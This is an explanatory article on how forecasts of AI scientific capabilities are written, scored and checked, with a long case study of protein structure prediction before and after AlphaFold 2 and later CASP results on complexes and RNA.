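# Forecasting what AI will be able to do in specialised fields of science

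## How a forecast of a scientific capability is made and scored

Forecasting the scientific capabilities of artificial intelligence means estimating when an AI system will first reach a stated level of performance in some field of science, such as predicting the structure of a protein or proving a conjecture that has been open for a century. A level of performance is called a capability milestone if one can date when an AI system first reaches it. AI researchers make these forecasts in surveys, members of the public make them on online platforms, and a handful of research institutes make them by measuring past progress and extrapolating from it. Governments and funders use the forecasts in planning. AI safety researchers are also interested in them because a system that can do science on its own could speed up work on dangerous technologies or on safety itself.

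In 2023, Eleni Angelou wrote *A Guide to Forecasting AI Science Capabilities*, an early attempt to organise the subject, for a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. The guide lists drivers to watch: computing power (how chip production will change and what a large model will cost to run), data (whether good data will run out before the models become powerful) and algorithms (whether present methods will stop working). Angelou also told the team to explain the mechanism behind every prediction, meaning the parts of a process and how they interact, and to consider whether progress would be smooth or come in jumps. The guide is mostly a reading list and gives almost no dates or probabilities, but forecasters still work with the same drivers.

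How much each driver matters depends on the kind of system. A specialised system is an AI model built and trained for one scientific task. The same team's survey, by Angelou, Tilli and colleagues, gives as examples AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, and AtomNet, which predicts how small molecules act on a drug target. Both learn from data that people produced by hand, so the supply of such data limits them. A general-purpose model is a large language model that can be used for many tasks, alone or as an agent using tools. In 2023 the team judged these models the closest to designing and testing experiments, while the specialised ones only proposed leads. Forecasters of a specialised system therefore look at the field's archive of measurements and at whether a capable group will take on the problem. For a general-purpose model, they watch the growth of the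 whole AI industry, because skill at chemistry may emerge as a by-product of training on many subjects.

### Writing the question

"When will AI solve biology?" is too vague to score, because two people could reasonably disagree about the answer. Angelou's guide shows how hard it is to make such a question precise. It replaces the question of when an AI paper will fool reviewers with "when can the model do science", and gives a well-cited paper as one possible sign. That is better, but a forecaster would still have to specify how many citations the paper needs and whether it counts if a person chose the topic.

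Before making a forecast, forecasters agree on resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether and when an event has happened. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asks writers in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to define every term, name a public source for the answer, and say what happens in unusual cases or if the source disappears. The guidelines also borrow a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to tell definitively if the event had happened. "Will AI solve biology?" fails this test, but a version that passes might be "Before 1 January 2030, will an AI system, with no human help after the first instruction, correctly answer at least 90% of a named set of questions about laboratory protocols, according to results posted by the test's publishers?" The drawback of the more precise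 question is that a system could reach that score and still be of little use in the laboratory.

Small phrases in a forecasting question can move the date it resolves by years. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems with a prize of a million dollars each. The system must work independently, so a proof by a mathematician and an AI together does not count. A correct proof also does not count until a peer-reviewed journal publishes it. If the question instead required acceptance by the Clay Mathematics Institute, it would resolve at least two years after publication, because the institute's rules require that wait.

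Vague terms cause problems when a forecast is scored. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet that by the end of 2021 some restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to decide. But precise wording introduces a bias. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a target narrow enough to verify is usually easier to hit than the broad idea behind it, so forecasting platforms probably give earlier dates than surveys that use the broad idea.

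### Three dates for one capability

In 2027, a model might pass a test of predicting how molecules bind to proteins. Chemists might trust it enough to skip some measurements in 2030, and a drug that began with one of its predictions might reach patients in 2040. All three dates are fair answers to "when will AI be able to do this?", and people who argue about timelines have often picked different ones. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is used in ordinary products and workflows, and when it measurably affects society. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, and economists when it will have effects, so a computer scientist's early date and an economist's late one can both be right.

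An AI system that passes a test can still be far from reliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the best AI agents scored below 20% on tasks that required them to replicate a whole scientific paper, though their output already looked plausible. By contrast, the European weather forecasting centre had put AI models into daily operation.

The delay between a new capability and its results is harder to estimate, because the precedents vary widely. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains across the sector trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades, but also ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. Software for scientists can spread like ChatGPT, but a drug or a new material takes longer because somebody has to make and test it. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a report from Epoch AI,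 a research institute that tracks trends in AI, forecasts that by 2030 AI will have capabilities that could transform several sciences, but adds that deployment may take longer.

### Where the numbers come from

Trend extrapolation extends a measured past rate of progress into the future. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland applies it to driverless taxis, which accounted for 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. His median forecasts were about 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, which match a share that doubles every year. The method cannot predict when a trend will break.

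A base rate is the frequency with which events of the same kind have happened before. For example, the share of drug candidates that pass clinical trials is a starting probability that a new candidate will pass. Most of the disagreement is over whether events of the same kind should include all candidates, only those for the same disease, or only those that an AI system designed.

Forecasts can also come from human judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began with more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Experts can disagree widely. Sarma and colleagues report that when LEAP asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, one quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81% and another quarter gave 30%.

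Forecasters who reason from inputs estimate when there will be enough data, computing power and effort to produce a capability. In the best-known example, published in 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI developers could afford computation on the scale of the human brain and arrived at a median date of about 2050 for human-level AI. Analysts who later put newer trends into such models got dates around 2030. These forecasts depend on the assumption, which nobody has demonstrated, that this much computation would be enough.

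Careful forecasters combine these methods. Mayland first checked the definitions and confirmed that the starting figure was calculated the same way as the figure that would resolve the question. He then extended the trend and finished with a pre-mortem, which means imagining that the forecast has failed and working out why. An accident followed by a regulatory backlash could set growth back by a year, which matters a great deal when the quantity is doubling. The median expert on the panel had the same starting figure but forecast 7.3% for 2027, more than three times Mayland's number. Mayland guessed that the experts had given too little weight to regulators and to the physical work of expanding from city to city.

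### A spread of dates

These forecasts are better stated as a probability distribution than as a single year. The forecaster divides 100% among the possible years, reserving some for "much later" and "never". The median is the date with half of the probability on either side. Before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, 17 forecasters on the Metaculus question about an independent AI proof together put 26.5% before 2030 and 7.3% after 2070, with the median at December 2035 and the upper quartile at August 2045. The exact figures mean little with so few forecasters, but the distribution has a typical shape, with a short, steep early side and a late side that trails off for decades.

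Uncertainty about the date of a future event is lopsided partly because the event cannot happen earlier than today, while its delay has no limit. The other reason is uncertainty about the rate of progress. Suppose AI systems have 40 points still to gain on a test, and the best guess is that they will gain 4 points a year, with half that rate and double that rate equally likely. The best guess gives a wait of ten years. Doubling the rate shortens the wait by five years, but halving it adds ten years. This asymmetry is present even before allowing for a lack of data or for details in the resolution criteria.

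A median on its own hides all this, and sometimes it hides more. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP's members forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, by which the institute meant an affordable system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. It is tempting to report that experts expect such AI by 2050. But the 2050 figure applies only inside the 80%. For one person who held all of these median views, the chances would be:

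| By the year | If it happens before 2100 | Overall (multiplied by 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s, but it is already one in five by 2039. That is too high for a planner to ignore, and someone who had heard only "2050" would not know about it.

### Scoring a forecast

Once a question has resolved, the usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 10% to something that then happened scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If it had not happened, the same forecast would have scored 0.01. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. A probability distribution over dates can be scored in the same way by adding up the probability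 before a deadline, so the Metaculus forecast above becomes 26.5% for "before 2030".

Squaring the difference rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term comes from the randomness of the event, and the forecaster cannot change it. The first term is smallest when p equals q, so shading a forecast towards caution or drama can only make the expected score worse.

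A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If the true chance of an event is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.21 on average and one who says 60% will score 0.22. But on any one question, the better forecaster will score either 0.09 or 0.49, depending on the outcome. Distinguishing a gap of 0.01 from chance takes more than 300 independent questions. No scientific field has that many AI milestones, and those it has are far from independent, since one strong new model can decide a dozen of them at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of its large tournament on existential risk, drew on 38 resolved questions across several subjects. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This shared error is better evidence than any one person's score, though it could still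 reflect a single surprise, the speed at which language models improved.

### Measuring a jump

Some advances arrive well ahead of any trend, as AlphaFold 2 did in protein structure prediction. The word for this is discontinuity, and it has a measure in years:

discontinuity = (new result − trend value) ÷ earlier yearly gain

If scores on a test have been rising by 2 points a year and a new system scores 20 points above the trend line, that is a ten-year jump. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a quantity that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 a year, so the trend value today is 610. A new development raises it to 800, which is 190 units above the trend, or 95 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts counts a jump of ten to a hundred years as a moderate discontinuity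 and anything above that as a large one. It adds the label "robust" when the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure from it unmistakable.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined 38 technological trends, from bridge spans to chess programs, for sudden jumps in progress. Twenty contained a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 12 contained a robust jump of at least 100 years. The researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so the share with robust 100-year jumps, about a third, is closer to an upper limit than to a base rate. Of the new data points in a trend, 1.4% were large, robust jumps.

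The number of years depends heavily on the trend used for comparison. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a steeper curve that also fits the record. Because the size of an advance is divided by the earlier yearly gain, a modest improvement in a stagnant field can count as a century of progress. Famous advances in fast-moving fields can have very low scores for the same reason. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, scored less than ten years, based on a trend from only two earlier years of competition results.

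## Protein structure prediction and the forecasts made before AlphaFold 2

Biologists had been scoring computer predictions of protein shapes in the same blind test for 26 years when DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in 2020. One of them had published an extrapolation of the field's progress in 2018, so we can compare a forecast with its outcome unusually directly.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically several hundred, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein can do, such as carrying oxygen or binding a drug. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from a gene for a few cents. To find the shape, they have to purify the protein, then usually grow it into crystals and infer the shape from how the crystals scatter X-rays. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) estimates that a single structure costs roughly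 $100,000 to $300,000 and takes months to years.

A protein's sequence specifies its shape, so a computer should in principle be able to predict the shape from the sequence. But a chain of only 100 amino acids can take more than 10¹⁰⁰ shapes, far too many to try. Even with a list of candidate shapes, the formulas available for scoring physical plausibility were too inaccurate to pick the right one from others that scored almost as well. Scientists began simulating the physics of folding in the 1970s and for decades made very slow progress.

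### CASP and its scoring

In the early 1990s several research groups reported that they were close to solving the problem of predicting protein structures. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that some of these successes may have been "postdiction", meaning that the researchers already knew the structures they predicted. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and other scientists therefore started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which takes place every two years. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have not yet released or, in some cases, have not finished working out. Teams submit their predictions, and assessors compare these with the laboratory structures without knowing which team sent which prediction.

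Some targets have a relative with a known structure, which a team can use as a template. The hard ones, called free-modelling targets, have no detectable template. Predictions for these were essentially random in the first round. They were a little better in the second, which the *New York Times* reported under the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0".

The main score is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. A program lays the predicted shape over the measured one as closely as it can, then checks how far the central carbon atom of each amino acid is from its measured position. The distances are in ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre:

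GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. If a model has 40% of its atoms within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8, it scores 70. Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scale. A random model scores about 20, a score of 50 means that the overall fold is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too. Above 95, a model is as accurate as one built from experimental data.

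A stricter version, GDT_HA, halves all four distances. The same model scores only 50 on GDT_HA if 20% of its atoms are within half an ångström. A forecaster using GDT_HA in 2018 would have thought the field much further from its goal than one using GDT_TS.

Overall progress largely stopped from the fifth round in 2002 until the twelfth in 2016. Lupas and colleagues, who helped to assess the 2020 round, put the best scores on hard targets at around 40 before 2018 and over 60 in 2018. *How is AI impacting science?* (Nielsen, 2023) gives typical winning scores of 30 to 50 in the 2010s and a score of 87 for AlphaFold 2 in 2020. Small changes in score between rounds mean little because some rounds have harder targets.

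### The extrapolation of December 2018

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018, with the original AlphaFold, and took first place on the hard targets. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had competed with his own model, tried to measure how unusual this was. He used the average gain per round between 2012 and 2016 as the expected progress. AlphaFold had improved on the previous best by about 1.8 times that amount, or roughly two rounds of progress in one.

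The field had made about half of this progress without DeepMind. The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, had improved by almost exactly as much as expected in one round, and AlphaFold added another round's worth. AlQuraishi also pointed out that the gain between 2014 and 2016 had been about as large in points, and that hardly any newspaper had noticed because academics had achieved it.

He then extended the trend line, with AlphaFold included. If the trend continued, the mean score on hard targets would reach about 85 in two more rounds, or four years, and one could call the problem of predicting overall shape solved. The goal was much further off on the stricter measure.

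AlQuraishi doubted this extrapolation. It relied on the last few rounds, which followed a decade in which the curve was flat, and he saw no reason to think the trend would continue without new conceptual breakthroughs. Laboratories were not producing new structures at an increasing rate, so researchers could not simply wait for more data to improve their predictions. He also suspected that people had left the conference too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

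### The result in 2020

One round after the first AlphaFold had made the best prediction for about a third of targets, AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for 88 out of 97, with a median score of 92.4 across all targets. AlQuraishi checked whether the median hid a group of failures and found that only five of 93 predictions scored below 70. Three of those five proteins normally sit in a complex with other chains, which AlphaFold 2 did not model. The other two structures came from a laboratory method that often captures flexible proteins with no single well-defined shape. The organisers rated the round's targets harder than those of the previous few rounds.

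The predictions were so good that one assessor wondered whether the team, then anonymous, had cheated. To test this, Lupas and colleagues entered a membrane protein as a target. They had been unable to determine its structure from their X-ray data for almost ten years, so no one could have known the answer. AlphaFold 2's model was accurate enough to let them solve the structure. The best models from other teams had the right overall fold but too many local errors to be much help.

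In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi denied having predicted AlphaFold 2's results, though some readers credited him with doing so. In 2018 he had expected a median score between 70 and 90 by 2022. He had not expected scores above 90 for most targets, which require the details to be right, until the late 2020s. He had also expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022. AlphaFold 2 had an error of 1.6 ångströms in 2020, while the next best team was about where he had expected the field to be.

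AlQuraishi's forecasts were two years too late for the overall shape and about eight years too late for the details. The second figure is weaker evidence because he wrote that expectation down only after the event. However, people who misremember their forecasts usually make themselves look more accurate, and the expectation he reported made him look less so. His 2018 forecast cannot be given a Brier score because he stated no probabilities. A central guess of 2022 is compatible with either a one-in-five or a one-in-a-hundred chance of success in 2020.

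From early 2019, forecasters on Metaculus publicly gave a better than 80% chance of a breakthrough in protein folding by 2031. Spread evenly over the twelve years, 80% comes to less than 7% a year, or about 13% for the two years before AlphaFold 2's result. The forecasters therefore expected a breakthrough, but probably not so soon. Their forecast is also hard to score because AlphaFold 2 did not technically meet the question's strict definition of a breakthrough.

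### How many years ahead of the trend?

Applying the discontinuity formula to CASP requires a simplified series of scores for the hard targets: 40 in every round from 2002 to 2016, 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. The table shows the 2020 scores predicted by extending straight lines from different starting years through the 2018 score.

| Trend starts in | Yearly gain before 2020 | Trend value for 2020 | AlphaFold 2's lead |
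|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1.25 points | 62.5 | 19.6 years |
| 2010 | 2.5 points | 65 | 8.8 years |
| 2014 | 5 points | 70 | 3.4 years |
| 2016 | 10 points | 80 | 0.7 years |

AI Impacts calls an advance a moderate discontinuity if it is at least ten years ahead of the previous trend. AlphaFold 2 meets that threshold only if the trend is measured from 2008 or earlier. Measured from 2016, it was less than a year ahead. AlQuraishi's extrapolation, from a score of about 60 in 2018 to 85 in 2022, puts it 2.3 years ahead.

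The lead also depends on how the line is fitted. A least-squares fit through all nine rounds from 2002 to 2018 gives more weight to the flat years and increases the lead from 19.6 years to 57. If the first AlphaFold is treated as part of the same jump, so that the trend stops in 2016, the yearly gain is zero and the lead can't be calculated.

A reader might give little weight to any one of these numbers, since choosing a start year means making an assumption about what caused the progress. Fitting a line from 2002 means assuming that the old methods would have carried on as before. But the methods had changed by 2016, when teams began to combine evolutionary data with deep learning, so the later start years are a better guide to what a well-informed observer should have expected. However, they leave only two or three data points.

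The measured size of AlphaFold 2's jump also depends on which proteins are used as targets. On some, the next best method scored about 20 out of 100, no better than chance, and AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90. On easy ones, the next best method was already in the mid-80s and AlphaFold 2 reached about 95. If the next best method represents the trend and the trend rises by 2.5 points a year, the first gap equals 28 years of progress and the second equals 4. A forecaster who tracked only easy targets could not have recorded a large jump, because scores were already close to the maximum.

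### What made the jump possible

The first requirement was data. Since the 1970s, laboratories have deposited the structures they determine in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2. Determining those structures had cost many billions of dollars of public money. DeepMind also had the network predict structures that had not been determined, then trained it on the predictions to which it assigned high confidence scores.

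Nielsen describes later experiments showing that a much smaller archive would have been enough. The developers of OpenFold, an open-source near-copy of AlphaFold 2, retrained it on 10,000 randomly chosen structures and got about the same performance as with the full set. With only 1,000, it still did slightly better than the first AlphaFold. The number of structures was therefore probably not what had held the field back in the years before 2020, and a forecaster could not have predicted when the breakthrough would come by counting them.

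Evolution supplied a second kind of data. When two amino acids are far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may stop the protein from working unless the other changes too. Biologists can line up the sequences of related proteins from many species (an alignment) and look for positions that tend to change together. These positions are probably close in space, and with enough such pairs biologists can work out the fold.

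Researchers had hoped to use correlated mutations to predict structure since the start of CASP, but for years they looked at one pair of positions at a time and could not tell direct contacts from indirect links. From around 2010, new statistical methods considered all the pairs at once. Deep learning then made contact predictions much more accurate, notably in work by Jinbo Xu's group. By 2018, Xu and DeepMind were independently predicting the distances between amino acids instead of only whether they touch. The first AlphaFold predicted a probability for each possible distance. It combined these probabilities into an energy-like score, then repeatedly adjusted the shape of the chain to lower that score until the shape settled.

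AlphaFold 2 works directly on the aligned sequences, which DeepMind had previously reduced to statistics about pairs of amino acids. It uses attention, a technique from language processing that lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. The network forms a rough map of distances from the sequences, uses the map to reweight the sequences, and repeats this many times. This filters out misleading sequences and can detect patterns that involve more than two amino acids. It probably also explains why AlphaFold 2 did well on proteins with few known relatives, where earlier methods had failed.

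DeepMind also trained the whole system end to end, adjusting every part together to make the final three-dimensional structure more accurate. In earlier systems, one program learned to predict distances and another turned them into a shape. The first program could do well at its own task and still produce distances that no real object could have. End-to-end training penalises that kind of error directly. Another part of the network refines the atoms' positions in three dimensions, where it can account for several atoms at once.

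Finally, one well-funded team put all of this together. The academic groups were competing, so they worked separately and largely in secret. In 2018 Xu had the better description of distances and Zhang had the better folding software, and AlQuraishi thought that without DeepMind these two advances might not have been combined until 2020. DeepMind could also test and discard ideas quickly. Halfway through the 2018 contest, its team found that a simple downhill search worked as well as its elaborate folding procedure, and switched. AlQuraishi guessed that about half of the first AlphaFold's improvement came from ideas and half from engineering. Training AlphaFold 2 took about 128 of Google's AI chips for several weeks, which is a lot for a university but not surprising for a problem of this kind, so computing power alone does not explain AlphaFold 2's improvement over the first version.

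Most of these ingredients were visible in 2018. The archive was public, and the evolutionary methods had already raised scores. AlQuraishi and another group had each built an end-to-end model. Attention was well known in language processing, though applying it to raw alignments was largely new. DeepMind had just shown that it was interested in the problem.

Nobody could see how well the components would work together. The end-to-end models of 2018 were not competitive, partly because they used much less evolutionary information than their rivals, so their results showed little about what the approach could do with a full alignment. AlQuraishi knew all the components and had invented a version of one of them, yet AlphaFold 2 still astonished him. A careful observer might have put more probability on 2020 than he did, but I doubt that a list of components could have justified naming that year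 as the most likely.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on sudden progress

In September 2021, ten months after the result, AlphaFold 2 came up in an argument about the future of AI in general. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had argued in a 2018 essay that AI would transform the world gradually, because a slightly worse but already useful system would come before any very powerful one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the 2000s, expects more abrupt change. The two discussed the essay in a long online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

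Yudkowsky offered AlphaFold 2 as an example of a sudden advance, one that shocked the field even though the first AlphaFold had already done so. He supposed that its components had precedents, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine them and that no competitor had a system 90% as good. He accepted that the first AlphaFold was a forerunner, but did not think this made the change gradual in any sense that matters, because only the second version was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's structure.

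Christiano measured progress by economic value. He said he had no idea what AlphaFold 2 was good for or how many people worked on the problem, and guessed that the system's value was fairly small. He would be surprised if research spending regularly produced far more value than it cost, but not if a single case, picked out because it went well, returned ten times its cost. He also expected jumps in fields that had received little investment. He said that a leap like that of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, happens when a large laboratory takes over from individual programmers, and that even then it amounts to a few years of progress. He thought that by the time AI could transform the economy, competitors would have invested too much for anyone to pull ahead like this.

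The CASP results support Yudkowsky on accuracy. On the hardest targets, the second-best models scored below 60, while AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80. Christiano's "few years" also fits the record, at least for trends that start in 2014 or later. Their main disagreement is about whether the most important AI research will resemble protein folding, with one large laboratory among many small groups, or an industry in which several rich companies pursue the same goal. A single case cannot settle this, even if both men agree on all of the scores. Applying Christiano's test would also require figures for DeepMind's spending and the value of the predictions, which neither man gave.

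Christiano's main complaint was that Yudkowsky kept saying events had surprised people with Christiano's views, but would not say in advance what he expected to happen next. In the comments that followed, they found a question with a deadline: whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025.

### What "solved" covered

At the end of the 2020 conference, Moult declared the structure prediction problem solved for single protein chains. People use "protein folding" for several different problems, and AlQuraishi separated predicting the shape of one chain from predicting how several chains fit together, which shapes a protein switches between, and the path by which it folds. AlphaFold 2 could do the first. AlQuraishi estimated that, given a set of related sequences, its predictions were accurate to within 3 or 4 ångströms more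 than 90% of the time for ordinary proteins that do not need a partner or a metal atom to hold their shape.

He considered this a solution because the remaining work on static shapes had become engineering. Experts now knew that an answer existed and roughly what it would take to extend it to complexes and unusual proteins, even if the work was long. The folding path was different. That was still a scientific problem, and he would not guess whether it would take five years or a hundred. Lupas and colleagues agreed that AlphaFold 2 could find the structure of most proteins that have a stable one, but they called it a first step, because biologists also want to know how a protein moves and what it binds to. (Later CASP rounds tested RNA and molecular complexes, with more mixed results.)

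When a forecast resolves depends on its resolution criteria. "An AI system predicts most single-chain structures to near-experimental accuracy" resolves in 2020, but "AI solves protein folding" does not if the criteria include predicting the path by which a protein folds.

### What AlphaFold 2 did to experiments

DeepMind and a European bioinformatics institute released predictions for about 350,000 proteins in July 2021 and expanded the collection to more than 200 million a year later. Laboratories might do fewer experiments if a free prediction is nearly as good, but a predicted shape can also make an experiment easier, for example by giving researchers a starting model for interpreting their X-ray data.

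Mohnen and Gans studied which effect was stronger, using 530,495 proteins and the structures that laboratories deposited between 2017 and 2025. AlphaFold 2 gives a confidence score for each amino acid in a prediction, so they could calculate how much of each protein it covered with usable accuracy. They compared proteins with high and low coverage by how the number of new structures changed after the release. They left out coronavirus proteins, which had attracted a burst of emergency research.

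For a fully covered protein, the rate of new structures rose by 41%. All of the clear growth came from further structures of already solved proteins, which rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not rise, and those that laboratories produced tended to be closer to proteins with known shapes. Scientists deposited more structures of proteins in new positions or bound to other molecules, which AlphaFold 2 does not supply, but fewer with a fold that nobody had seen before.

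The obvious weakness is that AlphaFold 2 does best on proteins from well-studied families, which might have attracted more work anyway. Mohnen and Gans try to account for this by allowing proteins with different histories to follow different trends after 2021. Their method also compares proteins with one another, so if a laboratory drops a poorly covered protein to work on a well-covered one, the gap between them widens although the total number of experiments stays the same. The 41% therefore does not measure the growth of the whole field. The shift towards familiar proteins is the more interesting finding, because those structures will train the next generation of prediction systems. A forecaster who only counts new entries in the Protein Data Bank could overestimate how much such systems will learn about unfamiliar proteins.

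The study also allows a partial check on AlQuraishi's 2020 forecasts about experimental methods. He expected X-ray crystallography to benefit at first and then decline after three to five years. He saw better prospects for cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen proteins and is well suited to large complexes. Mohnen and Gans found a significant rise in cryo-electron microscopy. They could not distinguish the effect on X-ray work from zero, so the expected decline had not appeared in their data by 2025.

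## RNA, molecular complexes and drug binding after AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 predicted the shape of one protein chain at a time, but proteins rarely work alone. They form complexes with other proteins, attach to DNA and RNA, and change their behaviour when a small molecule such as a drug binds to a pocket on their surface. In 2021 it was reasonable to expect that the same methods would soon handle these cases. That expectation can be checked against results from CASP, which began testing protein complexes as a separate category in 2014 and added RNA, bound small molecules and proteins with several shapes in 2022.

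### Forecasts for the end of 2023

In 2021 the researcher Ben Snodin spent a few hours thinking about what AI would soon do for science and posted some forecasts. Snodin gave an 80% chance that DeepMind or another group would announce excellent performance on multi-domain proteins by the end of 2023, and a 70% chance for protein complexes. A domain is a stretch of a protein chain that folds into its own compact unit, and long proteins often have several.

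Multi-domain proteins looked very similar to the problem DeepMind had already solved, and AlQuraishi had thought in December 2020 that AlphaFold 2 handled them well. Success with complexes was less certain. DeepMind seemed to want to tackle them, and there was a lot of data, though roughly a tenth as much as for single proteins. Snodin acknowledged that this shortage might prevent success, or that complexes might be a different kind of problem. DeepMind might also change its priorities, lose key people or delay an announcement for publicity.

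Within days of the release of AlphaFold 2's code, users found it could predict the structures of protein pairs if they fed it both sequences with a large gap between them. couteiral, who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, recalls in the essay *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* that DeepMind soon released a dedicated version, AlphaFold-Multimer. DeepMind did not enter CASP15 in 2022, but The Decoder reported that teams using modified versions of AlphaFold had predicted complexes much better than anyone had in 2020. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, CASP's organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), call the gain a huge leap but say the predictions probably did not quite rival experiment.

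Whether the 70% forecast came true depends on the word "excellent", which Snodin knowingly left vague. The forecast has a Brier score of 0.09 if a huge leap counts as excellent, and 0.49 if the predictions had to match experiments. The 80% forecast is better supported. In 2024 the best models of single proteins had a median GDT_TS above 90, and 42 of the 54 items scored were whole proteins, not domains cut out of them. Large targets are still difficult, though. Of the 21 items on which nobody reached 90, 18 came from targets of at least 500 amino acids.

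Snodin was wise to include "some other group", because a forecast that only DeepMind would show these results at CASP would have failed for reasons unrelated to the science. By August 2026 the company had dissolved its AlphaFold team, as Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* reports, while outside groups continued the work.

### Complexes with and without an evolutionary record

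CASP judges a complex largely by the contacts between its chains:

F1 = 2pr ÷ (p + r)

Here p is the share of predicted contacts that are real, and r is the share of real contacts that the model found. If 75% of a model's predicted contacts are real and it finds 86% of the real contacts, it scores 0.8. The median score for the best models in CASP16, the 2024 round, was about 0.8, a little higher than in 2022, but the targets may have been slightly easier.

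A typical user gets worse results than an average of 0.8 suggests. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction*, report that half of the complexes got only partially good predictions and that more than 30% proved highly difficult. CASP16 also initially withheld the number of copies of each chain, which earlier rounds had always provided but which a laboratory studying a new complex may not know. Many teams worked out the number for about 70% of targets, usually from a related complex, but predictions were considerably better when teams knew it.

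Antibodies bound to their targets were the hardest common type of complex to predict. The matching mutations that AlphaFold uses to find contacts within a chain can also show where two proteins touch, if the two have evolved together. An antibody and its target have not, because the immune system produces the antibody by shuffling and mutating genes within one animal's lifetime. The most successful group on these targets used an older, physics-based program to generate many possible fits between the two molecules, then refined them with versions of AlphaFold. It clearly beat the groups that relied on AlphaFold alone, even those that ran it thousands of times, but its models for three of the eight targets were poor.

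### RNA

RNA is a chain of four kinds of building block that, like a protein, can fold into a specific shape. Predicting that shape was the clearest disappointment of the period. Deep learning did worse at it than human experts in 2022, and two years later the results were hardly better.

Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*, judged predicted structures of 35 RNA molecules and one piece of DNA using the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. They counted a score above 0.45 as an acceptable overall fold. At least one group reached that level on 21 of the 36 targets, but only two of those 21 lacked a template. The paper's counts imply that 17 of the 36 targets had no template, so at least one group succeeded on every target that had one. No prediction of a natural RNA with a previously unseen structure scored above 0.8.

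A trend line through these numbers could mislead, because a round with more templates would have produced a higher average even if the methods had not improved. After allowing for templates, Kretsch and colleagues found no notable gain over earlier blind tests.

Several groups correctly predicted the overall fold of a long RNA called OLE, even though it had no usable template. Biologists had sequenced many of its relatives, which suggests that related sequences might help with other RNAs. The teams were also good at predicting which bases pair up to form RNA's simple double-helical stretches, but they did badly on the rarer pairings and long-range contacts that hold those stretches together in three dimensions.

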